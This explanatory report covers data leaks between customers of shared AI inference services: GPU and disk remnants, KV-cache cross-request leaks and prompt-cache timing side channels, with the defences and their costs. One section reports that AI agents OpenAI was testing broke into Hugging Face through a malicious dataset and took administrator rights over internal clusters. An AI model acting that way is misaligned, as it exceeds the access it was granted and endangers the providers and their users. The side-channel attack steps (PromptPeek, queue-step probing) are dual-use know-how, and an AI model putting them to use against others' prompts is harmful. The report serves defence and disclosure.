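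That company, vCluster, replied that the provider had ignored its documentation. Its software can run tenants on shared or private machines, but it recommends shared ones only within a single organization whose users broadly trust each other. It designed the shared arrangement in 2021 for large companies' internal use. It says many GPU clouds understand that each tenant needs its own control plane but think that rules are enough to separate the programs on the machines. vCluster has a product to defend, yet it concedes that virtual machines, containers and network configurations all fail at times. It also describes the mistakes as ordinary, which is a problem for buyers because they cannot see a provider's configuration from the outside.

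### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

Wiz and SemiAnalysis stopped once they had proved their point. AI agents that OpenAI was testing went further when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. As in 2024, the entry point was a file that any user could upload.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents used a malicious dataset. The site processes uploaded datasets automatically, for instance to show a preview, using programs called workers that run in its production clusters. Hugging Face's later and longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the two routes the agents took into a worker. Elastic, which sells attack-detection software, summarizes them as file disclosure followed by code execution.

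The first route used a data format that lets a file refer to data stored elsewhere. The agents' file referred to the worker's own settings, so the worker returned its credentials and source code as if they were part of the dataset. The agents used these to prepare a second upload, containing a template that made the worker run their code when it filled the template in.

From the worker, the agents gained control of the machine, collected credentials for the cloud and the clusters, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Nanos and colleagues report that the attack began on July 9 and that the agents gained administrator rights over several clusters on July 11. They point out that Hugging Face had no rule to block pods configured with special privileges or access to the host's files. Such a rule would not have kept the agents out of the worker, but it would have made it harder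 for them to take control of the machine. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on July 13.

In its first account, Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. The company closed both routes, rebuilt the machines involved, replaced credentials and tightened the rules for starting pods. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

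Adrien Carreira, who helped write the longer account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. But a criminal could have taken the same path. It resembles the one from 2024, with an uploaded file leading to a worker, then to the machine's credentials and finally to the cluster. Hugging Face had fixed the earlier flaws and had been through outside testing, yet a different piece of software that read users' files still ran where the credentials could be reached.

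### Data left behind in GPUs and on disks

Memory and disks pass from one customer to the next. If nobody wipes them in between, an attacker who gets them next can read whatever data the previous customer left, without breaking through any barrier.

In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. GPUs have small areas of very fast memory where programs keep working values, and the affected GPUs did not clear these areas between programs. Sorensen and Khlaaf wrote a program that repeatedly read the leftover data while another user of the same AMD card questioned a language model. The program collected about 181 megabytes for each question to a model with 7 billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the answer with high precision.

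The flaw did not affect NVIDIA's GPUs, which most providers use. The attacker also had to run code on the victim's GPU, so a customer who only sends prompts could not have exploited it. Qualcomm released new firmware, and Apple fixed its newest chips. AMD responded with an optional mode that clears the memory and stops different programs from running side by side. An administrator has to switch it on, and it removes some of the benefit of sharing.

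Providers can divide one GPU among several customers in two main ways. With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole processor, without memory or fault isolation, according to NVIDIA's documentation. With partitioning, which NVIDIA calls Multi-Instance GPU, the hardware splits the processor into as many as seven parts, each with its own computing units and share of memory. When an 80-gigabyte H100 is split seven ways, each part has about 10 gigabytes of memory. That is too little for large language models, so partitioning matters mostly for small models and for customers who rent part of a GPU to run their own code.

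Partitions separate customers' workloads much better than time-slicing does, but not completely. In 2023, Zhenkai Zhang and colleagues found that partitions on NVIDIA's GPUs still shared a table of recently used memory addresses. Two programs in different partitions could pass data to each other by measuring how much the table slowed them down. To steal data this way, an attacker would first have to get a program into the victim's partition, so this is a smaller danger than leftover data.

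Time-slicing also exposes users to GPUHammer, an attack that researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated in 2025. A program that accesses memory in a rapid pattern can flip bits in neighbouring memory that belongs to another user. On one NVIDIA workstation card, a single flipped bit reduced the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. Error-correcting memory prevents this, but it reduces speed by up to 10 percent and usable memory by about 6 percent. The researchers saw no flips on the A100, a data-centre processor.

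Disks can leak in the same way. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that its Containers service could expose data from earlier customers' programs. According to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026), Cloudflare gave each container a disk made up of 64-kilobyte blocks from a common pool. When a customer deleted a container, its blocks went back to the pool, and Cloudflare had switched off the step that wipes a block before its next use. Researchers from the security firm Accomplish wrote 4 kilobytes into an unused block, read the whole block back, and found that the other 60 kilobytes still held the previous customer's data.

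They recovered leftover data in 18 of 24 attempts and found it on 20 of 22 machines, spread over four continents, so the cause was how the service worked rather than a fault in one server. The data included complete databases, browser profiles and files of credentials. An attacker could not choose a victim, but could repeat the attack on one server after another.

Linux developers had foreseen this problem. Thornber (2012), in *[NOTES] thinp zeroing*, gives the example of two virtual machines that draw on the same pool and explains that the system wipes every newly assigned block to prevent leaks. Wiping can make the disk write much more data than the customer does. Obenour (2022), in *Thin pool performance when allocating lots of blocks*, suspected that it was slowing down the building of virtual machines but, for security reasons, ruled out switching it off.

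Cloudflare states in an August 2026 preview copy of its documentation for Sandboxes, its product for running untrusted code, that each sandbox has its own virtual machine and cannot access other sandboxes' files. Sandboxes run on Containers, so the flaw affected them too. The leak did not require breaking out of a virtual machine, because the virtual machines shared an underlying pool of disk blocks.

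Cloudflare learned of the flaw on September 4 through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. It switched wiping back on, and by September 14 the attack no longer worked. Old data remained on disks already in use and in stored copies of container files, so the company also retired all those disks, cleared the copies and restarted servers during quiet hours, finishing on September 19. Cloudflare searched its records and found no sign that anybody else had used the method, but The Hacker News notes that the company did not say how far back the records went or when it had switched wiping off.

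### What layered isolation requires and costs

Cloudflare and SAP failed despite having large security teams, so a buyer cannot avoid these risks just by choosing a competent provider. But a provider can make sure that a single failure doesn't expose every customer. Wiz advises designers to "assume a vulnerability" and to put at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, around each customer's containers. Ben-Sasson and Riancho also suggest gVisor, software that handles a container's requests to the operating system so that they don't go straight to the host's kernel.

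Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design to separate tenants on shared hardware with virtual machines alone, though less serious than relying on containers alone. In their tests, they broke out of some virtual machines as well as containers. Hypervisors differ in quality, and AWS's mathematical proof for its own hypervisor doesn't apply to one that a small GPU cloud has left without updates. Customers with the most sensitive workloads need a server to themselves.

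A tenant with a whole server to itself still shares the network, the storage and the monitoring system, and each needs its own separation. vCluster suggests that providers check whether anyone has tried to reach machines outside a tenant's network from within it, whether the system enforces separation on the data itself or only on the dashboard, and whether a server gets a completely fresh installation when it passes to a new tenant. For servers with programmable network cards, that installation has to include the card. Internal services should require a password even from programs that are already inside, which SAP's failed to do.

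All these barriers weaken as researchers discover new flaws, so providers also need to install updates regularly. Only a handful of the GPU clouds that Nanos and colleagues tested had an automated system for following security announcements. Most of the others installed updates monthly or less often. One of the testers' main recommendations is to join a programme through which NVIDIA tells participating companies about flaws before the public learns of them. They know of only one GPU cloud, Together, that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cloudflare's experience suggests that such payments are worthwhile, since its customers' data might still be leaking without them.

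Part of the cost of separating customers is engineering. CoreWeave once kept its customers apart on a shared cluster much like the one in the worst SemiAnalysis case, with vCluster's software on top. According to vCluster, CoreWeave then had to build its own Kubernetes service, which took years and a big team. vCluster says its current products let a provider do the same in days, but that is a seller's estimate. The company is probably right that choosing how to separate customers is cheap before the first one arrives and expensive afterwards, because changing the method later means moving everyone to new machines.

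The other part is lost efficiency. Private servers can stand idle, and a server earns nothing while staff wipe and reinstall it. Stronger separation can also slow a service down. Cloudflare's Workers service runs small programs from many customers inside a single process so that they start quickly. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* describes how researchers used this arrangement to steal a login token from another program by measuring traces the processor leaves in its cache. Giving each customer a separate process would add a barrier against such theft, but it would use more memory and make programs slower to start.

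These measures help protect customers who only send prompts by keeping strangers' code off the machines that process their requests. But a virtual machine around the serving engine cannot prevent errors inside the engine, such as sending an answer to the wrong customer.

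## Can one customer's text end up in another customer's answer?

Yes, and it can happen without anyone attacking the provider. It happened at OpenAI in 2023 and at Cloudflare in 2026, both times because software authorized to handle all customers' data mixed up which data belonged to which request.

### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations, and a few saw the first message of someone else's new conversation. The bug also exposed billing data. *AI API security* (2026), by cside, a company that sells browser security software, reports that OpenAI notified about 1.2 percent of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. Another user might have seen their name, billing address, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their card.

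ChatGPT's servers kept frequently used data in Redis, an in-memory database, and reached it through a library called redis-py, which shared a set of open connections among users. On each connection, replies came back in the order of the requests, with no label to show which reply answered which request. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and the next request received it. This usually caused an error because the reply was the wrong kind of data, but when it was the right kind, the server showed it to the wrong user. A change OpenAI made on the day of the incident caused a spike in cancellations, which made this rare fault frequent enough to notice. OpenAI then added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it.

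### The Workers AI leak

The ChatGPT bug involved stored account data and never touched the model's calculations. At Cloudflare, the leaked text came out of the model itself.

Cloudflare launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on Workers AI on August 27, 2026. Until September 9, some of the model's answers contained text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes this to a mismatch in the company's own configuration, which triggered a bug in SGLang. According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), Cloudflare counted 155 affected answers, about a dozen a day, all to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens.

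The prefill machines had room in their KV cache for that many tokens. The model's context window, the longest text it accepts at once, was 1,048,576 tokens, so the cache could hold only about 65 percent of the longest permitted prompt. Cloudflare had started with a smaller window for the previous version. Its *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026) announced a window of 262,144 tokens, a quarter of what that model supports.

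Cloudflare's August article on running large models may explain why the prefill machines had so little room. For GLM-5.2, Cloudflare compressed the weights on the decode machines but not on the prefill machines, where compression slows the work down. It also compressed Kimi K2.6's cache only on the decode machines. If it set up GLM-5.3 the same way, a prompt could fit on a decode machine but be too long for a prefill machine.

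Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, reports that Cloudflare knew about the mismatch before launch but expected SGLang to refuse overlong prompts with an error. SGLang did refuse them, but the refused request carried on through the system:

1. A customer sent a prompt of more than 681,280 tokens. The decode machine reserved enough pages, or blocks, of its cache for the whole prompt.
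2. On the prefill side, the prompt did not fit. SGLang marked the request as rejected and replaced the prompt with a placeholder of one token.
3. A later check looked at whether the request had finished, but not at whether SGLang had rejected it. The request therefore continued.
4. The prefill machine sent over the keys and values for the placeholder, which filled a single page on the decode machine.
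5. The decode machine read all the pages it had reserved. Every page but one could still hold keys and values from earlier requests.
6. The customer received a fluent answer with the status code 200, which means success.

The old data was still there because engines normally save time by not erasing a finished request's pages, leaving the next request to overwrite them. This is safe as long as prefill writes every page before decode reads it, but here prefill wrote only one. Decode runs the same calculation regardless of whose keys and values it reads, so it used the leftover data in place of the customer's prompt. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, describes the leaked text as pieces of other users' requests.

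The leaked text came from requests sent to the same model shortly before. The customers who sent them didn't need to have written a long prompt for their text to leak, and they could have done nothing to prevent it. The figure of 155 counts answers, not the customers whose text leaked, and one answer could include text from several customers.

### Why the tests missed it, and how it came to light

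Before launch, Cloudflare tested status codes and whether the output streamed properly, and the faulty answers passed both tests. Catching the bug required checking the text of the answers, for instance by putting a made-up name at the start of a very long prompt and asking the model to repeat it.

Another SGLang user had already reported the bug on July 6, more than seven weeks before the launch, as a fault that made the model produce garbage. An operator with no outside customers would see only scraps of its own earlier requests, which look like nonsense and do little harm, but on a shared service the scraps would come from other customers' requests. Reports of garbage output from a serving engine should therefore be treated as possible leaks until somebody finds the cause.

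Language models sometimes produce irrelevant text on their own, so a customer who receives part of a stranger's prompt may easily assume the model made it up. The few incidents that providers have confirmed are therefore probably not the only ones.

Gadi Evron of the security firm Knostic reported the leak late on September 8 through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme, four days after someone used the programme to report the leftover data on disks. The next day Cloudflare reproduced the leak within 25 minutes of declaring an incident and took the model out of public use at 14:00 UTC. It corrected the configuration, installed a patched engine and reopened the model at 19:40. Cloudflare said no other model on Workers AI had the problem.

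Cloudflare found no evidence that anybody had exploited the bug deliberately, and said the affected requests looked like normal use of long prompts. This is plausible because, as Cloudflare explains in an earlier article, each new message in a coding session resends everything before it, so an ordinary session can grow past the limit and would then trigger the bug with every further message. An attacker could not have chosen a victim, and one collecting strangers' text would probably have sent more than a dozen long prompts a day. The price wouldn't have been much of an obstacle, since Cloudflare lists GLM-5.3 at $1.40 per million input tokens, or about 95 cents for a prompt just over the limit.

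Cloudflare handled the repair better than the public communication. On its status page, it described the incident as "increased errors" and did not mention exposed data. It published the full account almost seven weeks later, on the same day as a post by the SGLang team. Cloudflare had good reason to hold back the technical details, because other companies run the same engine and the recommended version came out only on October 19, but it could have told the customers involved without explaining the bug. Digital Matters and Cornelißen both point out that Cloudflare does not say in its account whether it contacted them.

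The prefill cache now has room for about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window. The patched engine rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines, and a new check compares the cache with the window before each launch. Cornelißen advises other operators to repeat that comparison whenever they change a model's weights, its numerical precision or how it is split across processors, since each change affects how much memory is left for the cache. SGLang prints the cache size at startup.

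### Data that arrives too late

The SGLang team's own post described a wider class of faults in the transfer from prefill to decode. Suppose a law firm's program times out and cancels its request while the prompt's keys and values are being sent between the two machines. The decode machine frees the pages it had reserved and assigns them to a hospital's request, but the prefill machine may still be sending. It uses RDMA, which writes directly into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor, so no program on the decode machine inspects the incoming data. The law firm's keys and values can then land in the hospital's pages, and the hospital's answer will draw on them.

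The team calls this a "distributed use-after-free". A use-after-free is a common bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. The bug is harder to prevent when one machine frees the memory while another is still writing to it.

Cornelißen writes that standard configurations have had this weakness since the 0.4 series of early 2025. It affects operators who run prefill and decode on separate servers and move the cache with the transfer programs Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. A single server that doesn't transfer its cache is not affected. Cancelled requests are common because users close windows and programs time out, but data reaches another request only if the engine reassigns the pages before the last write arrives. Cornelißen mentions no case in which this exposed a customer's text.

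SGLang 0.5.21 protects users of Mooncake and NIXL by default, and 0.5.22 extends this to MORI. Some fixes won't arrive until 0.5.23. Older release series get none of these fixes, so operators still running them have to move to a newer series to be protected. Operators who can't yet upgrade from 0.5.19 or 0.5.20 can use temporary settings, but the SGLang team says these don't replace the update.

Upgrades of this kind may become easier. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), from the organization behind the engine, promises clearer compatibility rules, starting with the version released on December 4. PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), from a Korean developers' forum, reports that this version also rejects some settings that the 0.5 series only warned about, adjusted or ignored. This is a sensible general policy after an incident in which an operator relied on the engine to flag a problem.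 The forum also notes that the release lacks two unrelated security fixes planned for version 1.0, so operators still need to check which fixes a version contains.

### Cache entries that match the wrong text

Prefix caching can also mix up customers if two different texts happen to have the same fingerprint. The engine then reuses the keys and values of one text for the other, so the answer is based partly on a prompt the customer never sent.

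vLLM originally computed its fingerprints with a function built into Python, which returns 64-bit numbers. Accidental matches are extremely rare at that length. With a million blocks in the cache and a billion lookups a day, a function that spread its results evenly would produce a false match about once in fifty years. But the Python function is designed for speed, and somebody who sets out to find two texts with the same fingerprint has a much better chance.

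CVE-2025-25183, a flaw that vLLM's developers disclosed in February 2025, made such a search practical. vLLM computes each block's fingerprint partly from the previous block's, and for the first block it used Python's value for "nothing" instead. In older versions of Python, the number derived from this value usually changed each time the program started, which made the fingerprints hard to predict. Python 3.12 made the number constant. An attacker who knew a prompt in use, such as the fixed instructions of a popular product, could look for a different text with the same fingerprint and send it first. The product's customers would then get answers based on the attacker's text. The attack is more useful for corrupting answers than for reading prompts, and the developers rated the flaw low in severity.

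Version 0.7.2 of vLLM fixed the flaw by using a starting value that changes at every launch. A cryptographic function such as SHA-256 gives stronger protection, because nobody has published a way to find two inputs with the same result. The developers didn't adopt one at first because it would be somewhat slower and use some extra memory, but they later added it as an option.

Some gateways and applications use a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and returns one whenever a new question is close enough in meaning to an earlier one. If two customers share a cache and both ask when their contract ends, one may get the other's date. An attacker can also plant a misleading answer to a question that other customers are likely to ask. Keeping a separate cache for each customer prevents both problems, although fewer questions can then be answered from the cache.

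### Tags, checksums and wiping

Cloudflare had already built a safeguard for its KV cache, which it described on August 3, just over three weeks before it launched GLM-5.3. It explained that with so many requests sharing the cache, "even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly." Each page gets a tag that changes whenever the engine reassigns the page. The server records which pages and tags each request should use, and checks that they still match before decode reads the cache. If they don't, it aborts the request.

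The company measured the overhead on a medium-sized model with two prefill and two decode units, using prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens.

| | One request | Two at once | Four at once | Eight at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of total output | 0.53% | 0.38% | 0.79% | 0.43% |
| Added delay for the slowest 5 percent | 0.42% | 0.54% | 0.63% | 0.80% |

An overhead of less than 1 percent is small for protection against showing customers each other's text. But the test used at most eight simultaneous requests, while Cloudflare runs up to 64 on some models, and the test prompts were about an eightieth as long as those that triggered the leak. The overhead could be different with more simultaneous requests or longer prompts.

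The check is off by default, and Cloudflare turns it on separately for each deployment. Neither Digital Matters nor Cornelißen reports whether it was on for GLM-5.3. Even if it was, it might well have missed the leak, because the tags show only whether a page belongs to the request that reads it. These pages did belong to the customer with the long prompt, but their content was wrong because prefill had never filled them. Data that arrives late causes the same problem, because the law firm's data ends up in a page that still belongs to the hospital. Tags work best against errors in the engine's own records, such as when a request keeps reading a page after the engine has given it to another request.

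A checksum, which is a short number calculated from a piece of data, tests the content because it almost always changes if the data does. SGLang has an option that lets the decode machine compare a checksum of the cache it received with a checksum of the cache the prefill machine sent. This could have caught the Workers AI leak if the comparison covered every page that the decode machine was about to read. It can also detect late data, but only if the data arrives before the comparison. The option is off by default because it adds work, and it does not yet support every model design.

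Wiping each page before its next use would have been the most direct way to stop the Workers AI leak. The customer would still have received a useless answer, but it would not have contained a stranger's text. The overhead may be small. In the Llama example from the start, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 2.6 gigabytes, which eight H100s can overwrite in roughly a tenth of a millisecond at full memory speed. In practice it would take longer, because the engine has to schedule the wiping around other work. Wiping does not prevent faults caused by late data or false matches, so an operator needs several safeguards to cover them all.

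Customers can't see which of these a provider uses. cside advises them to keep enough information about each request and answer to distinguish a model's mistake from an answer meant for somebody else. A customer that has its own serving engine may still run into all of these bugs, but the leftover text will be its own. That is an advantage, though a smaller one for a company whose departments aren't allowed to read each other's documents.

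## What response times and packet sizes reveal about prompts

Two kinds of outsider can learn something about a prompt even when the provider's software works as intended. Another customer can time their requests to find out whether somebody else has recently sent the same text. A person watching the network can record the size and timing of packets, even though encryption prevents them from reading the messages.

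### How a fast answer confirms a guess

With prefix caching, the inference engine skips the work on the beginning of a prompt if it has already processed the same text. If customers share a cache, one of them can test a guess about another's prompt by sending it and timing the first token. A fast response means the text was already cached. The attacker requests only one token of output, which keeps the price down and makes the total response time equal to the time to first token.

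Suppose a clinic's app fills in a fixed form with a patient's sex, age and weight. The attacker uses the same app, so only these three values are unknown. If the cache matches text token by token and each value is one token, the attacker can work out the values one at a time. With 2 possible values for sex, 100 for age and 200 for weight, this takes at most 2 + 100 + 200 = 302 requests.

vLLM's cache matches only whole blocks of 16 tokens. If the three values fall in the same block, a guess produces a hit only when all three are right, and there are 2 × 100 × 200 = 40,000 combinations. With small blocks the attacker adds up the possibilities, and with large ones they have to multiply them.

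Guessing free text is infeasible because the possibilities multiply with each unknown token. Addagada calculates that 16 unknown tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000 have about 10^83 possible values. An eight-digit account number in a known template has only 10^8, or between 10^4 and 10^6 if the attacker knows how the bank's numbers begin. Checking one account number takes a single request, whatever the block size. An attacker with a list of a bank's customers could check each one and learn whose accounts the staff had just looked up.

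The attacker can't simply repeat an unclear measurement. The engine caches every guess, so a repeated guess gets a fast response whether or not anyone else ever sent it.

### PromptPeek

One extra matching token saves far too little time to measure reliably over the internet. *I Know What You Asked*, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes an attack called PromptPeek that instead uses the order in which answers come back. SGLang's scheduler put waiting requests with the longest match in the cache first, so even one more matching token moved a request up the queue.

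Suppose the victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has already worked out the first three words. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker's own language model proposes likely next words, such as "a", "an" and "the".
2. The attacker sends a batch of dummy requests that end in an unlikely symbol, "Imagine you are %". They keep the engine busy, so that later requests have to queue.
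3. The attacker sends the three candidates, followed by more dummies.
4. The engine has cached the dummy text by now, so each waiting dummy matches four tokens. The correct candidate also matches four, because the victim's prompt is in the cache, and the wrong ones match three.
5. The correct candidate comes back between the two groups of dummies. The wrong ones come back last.

Wu and colleagues tested this on one NVIDIA A100 processor running Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Knowing nothing about the prompts in advance, they recovered 899 of 1,000 short instructions fully and the other 101 partly. With messier prompts from an online marketplace, they recovered 56 of 180 fully and 102 partly, and failed on 22. Their headline success rate of 95 percent counts partial recovery as success. Each token took 126 to 212 guesses on average, not counting the dummies.

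Knowing the template greatly reduced the average number of guesses per token, to between 50 and 132. A few very hard tokens accounted for most of that average, and more than 90 percent of tokens took fewer than ten guesses. In one case, 60 requests revealed a user's sex, age, weight and height.

The server in these tests handled very little traffic. Prompt recovery worsened with more than 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request a second, because their prompts pushed the victim's prompt out of memory. Wu and colleagues did not try the attack on a public cloud, where the attacker's guess would also have to reach the machine that holds the victim's cache. Sun and Xiao (2026) found in *Where the Savings Go* that SGLang 0.5.16 takes requests in order of arrival by default, so a longer match no longer moves a request up the queue.

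### An audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers for shared caches in September and October 2024. They used two accounts, in different organizations wherever the provider had organizations. From the first account, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. From the second, they sent a prompt that began with the first 4,750 of those letters and measured the time to first token. For comparison, they also timed prompts from the second account that nobody had sent before. They collected 250 timings of each kind.

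The researchers then applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two sets of numbers lie and how probable such a gap would be if both came from the same source. They reported caching only if that probability was below one in 100 million. This strict threshold makes false alarms very unlikely, but it also causes the test to miss some caches. One was DeepSeek's, which the company openly describes and the researchers could see working in the token counts.

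The test detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache among different customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected only an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for use in search. The first account there had to send its prompt 25 times before the second could detect it. Chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within an organization, as the companies had documented.

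The timing also revealed which of two common designs OpenAI's embedding model had, a detail OpenAI had not published. A cache can reuse the beginning of a prompt only if each token's calculation ignores the tokens after it, so the cache hits showed that the model worked this way.

Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI closed the leak in its embedding model. One member of the team co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers where the test found no caching. The researchers say they tested Together AI the same way as the others and did not tell it the results in advance.

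They also tried to recover unknown prompts token by token, but failed. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token ruins every later guess.

### Gateways that pool their customers

Providers now generally keep a separate cache for each organization, workspace or account. A gateway can unintentionally undo this separation by forwarding all its customers' requests with its own API key, because the provider then treats those customers as one and they share a cache.

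*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested in late 2025 whether one account could detect another's prompts through a provider's cache. It found no sharing between separate accounts held directly with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. When two accounts used the marketplace OpenRouter instead, one could detect the other's prompts at all three providers. The second account found all of the first account's test prompts in the cache at Groq and 4.8 percent of them at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when each OpenRouter account supplied its own key for the provider.

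Groq and OpenAI report in their replies how many input tokens came from the cache, so Fahey did not need to time the responses. The providers include this count for billing, since cached tokens are cheaper. The count is a much better signal for an attacker than response time, because it is exact and network delays don't affect it.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) used these counts to test five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM, with four requests from two accounts, Alice and Bob. Alice sent a long random prompt, Bob sent the same one, Alice repeated hers, and Bob sent a different one. With OpenAI's models, all five gateways reported 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 cached tokens. Bob's first request had read the cache entry created by Alice's. The zero for his second request shows that the cache does not report a hit for everything.

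None of the five gateways gives each customer a separate key by default. Providers also limit how many separate caches an operator can have. OpenAI separates caches by organization, and an operator cannot simply buy more organizations. Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows at most 100 workspaces per organization. A gateway with thousands of customers therefore has to make some of them share a cache.

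Sun and colleagues also tested the closed chat models most popular on OpenRouter in the last week of July 2026. Of 28 models, 12 let one account read another's cache on at least one route, one did not, 11 gave no clear result and four were not tested. The 12 models received a third of the sample's traffic. Fahey had already reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged his report and asked to see his code, but he heard nothing after inviting its staff to view it.

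Providers cache only prompts that share a long beginning, with minimums of 256 and 1,024 tokens on the routes tested. These minimums do little to protect users of coding agents such as Claude Code, which put thousands of tokens of public instructions before whatever the user types. An attacker can copy these instructions and start guessing the text that follows them.

On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered text they had not known, a series of eight words, each from a list of four. There were 65,536 possibilities, and they got all eight words right with 258 requests, half of which were a control run. This was a favourable case, because with 2,048 possible words at each position the same procedure would take 98,370 requests. Some routes report cached tokens only in steps of 128, which hides most single-token differences.

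### Do laboratory conditions overstate the danger?

The test conditions probably make stealing whole prompts look easier than it is. PromptPeek was tested on a nearly idle server, and Sun and colleagues chose their target from very short lists. All these teams rightly attacked only their own accounts or simulated users, so none has shown the recovery of a stranger's private text. The only team that tried extraction by timing on commercial services failed.

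Traffic from other users also makes timing a less reliable sign of whether a prompt is cached. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this on a small vLLM server that real people were using throughout. He sent pairs of prompts, one cached and one not. With no added load, the cached prompt was faster in 79 percent of pairs. When he added two programs that sent requests continuously, the figure fell to 63 percent, where chance would give 50. Increasing the number of programs from two to eight made little further difference.

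In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the time difference also depends on the model and the hardware. It is largest with long shared texts, large models and slow processors. At high request rates it almost disappears, because requests spend much more time in the queue than the cache saves.

This doesn't make a shared cache safe. Providers keep cached text for between five minutes and 24 hours, so an attacker can wait for load to drop. Load doesn't affect the reported token counts. An attacker also doesn't need to recover any text to confirm a guess. For example, a competitor with a leaked copy of a company's confidential instructions could check whether they are genuine and still in use. This takes one good measurement, and the tests at OpenRouter show that it works on a commercial service. The attacker learns only that some customer sent the text, but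 in a pool of three or four customers that may be enough to identify which one.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is a separate cache for each customer. The engine can still keep everything in the same memory by mixing a different secret value, called a salt, into the fingerprint of each customer's first block. Because the fingerprints are chained, two customers' fingerprints never match, even if their texts do. vLLM lets the operator set a salt for each request.

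In 2025, Gu and colleagues expected full separation to cost little, because different users would rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. Coding agents have since made shared beginnings much more common. Sun and colleagues calculated that if customers put the public instructions of five such agents in front of 5,713 real chat requests, full separation would make the input between 2.29 and 3.14 times as expensive.

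Most of that overhead comes from recomputing instructions that anyone can look up. The gateway or provider can instead share the public part and begin the separation at the first private token. In the same calculation, this added only 1.7 to 2.5 percent. Addagada independently estimates that it would keep about 93 percent of the time saved when 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are public. Neither figure was measured on a running service, and the operator must know exactly where the public part ends. If it ends in the middle of a block, the first private tokens share that block and leak.

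Other systems try to determine automatically what is safe to share. SafeKV keeps new text private until a detector clears it. CachePrune shares only text it classifies as harmless, which at its strictest setting means fixed instructions and retrieved documents. CacheSolidarity lets a second customer reuse a text once, then marks it and blocks further reuse beyond that point. In *Mirage* (2026), the cache stays shared and the system disguises response times only after it detects a pattern of probing.

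| Defence | Reported cost or saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each customer | Input costs 2.29 to 3.14 times as much | Calculation by Sun and colleagues |
| Separation after the public part | Input costs 1.7 to 2.5 percent more | The same calculation |
| SafeKV | First token 12 percent later, against 50 percent with separate caches | SafeKV's developers, as Abu Bakar reports |
| CacheSolidarity | Up to 70 percent more reuse and 30 percent less delay than separate caches | Tests by Pennas and colleagues |
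| Random delay | 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer to nearly hide a hit | Calculation by Sun and Xiao from recorded response times |

Customers can also protect themselves by putting a random string at the very start of a prompt. It acts as their own salt, because nobody else's text will match it. Sun and colleagues found that a sufficiently long string takes up about 20 tokens. The string can confuse a model, though. A small model that had solved all 100 tasks in one set solved only 79 or 85 with the string in front, depending on the wording. They saw no such loss in a short trial with a commercial model. If a gateway lets customers use their own key with the provider, that is the better choice.

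### Can a provider share the cache and hide the hits?

Several researchers have proposed keeping the cache shared but delaying hits so that they take as long as misses. Gu and colleagues mention this option, which removes the speed advantage for customers but still saves the provider computation. Sun and Xiao argued in November 2026 that it cannot work as proposed, because the saved computation affects the timing of other requests.

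In each step, an engine processes up to a fixed number of tokens (2,048 in the paper's main tests), taking waiting requests in order. A request that hits the cache uses less of the step, so the requests queued behind it move forward. The paper argues that an attacker can therefore tell whether a guess hit the cache by watching the next request in the queue instead of the answer to the guess.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a text of 256 tokens is in the cache. They first send a long request to keep the engine busy. Then they send the text with 48 new tokens after it, immediately followed by another request of 2,000 new tokens. If the text is cached, the engine has 48 + 2,000 = 2,048 tokens to process, which fit exactly into one step. If it is not, the engine has 256 more tokens to process, and the 2,000-token request has to wait for another step.

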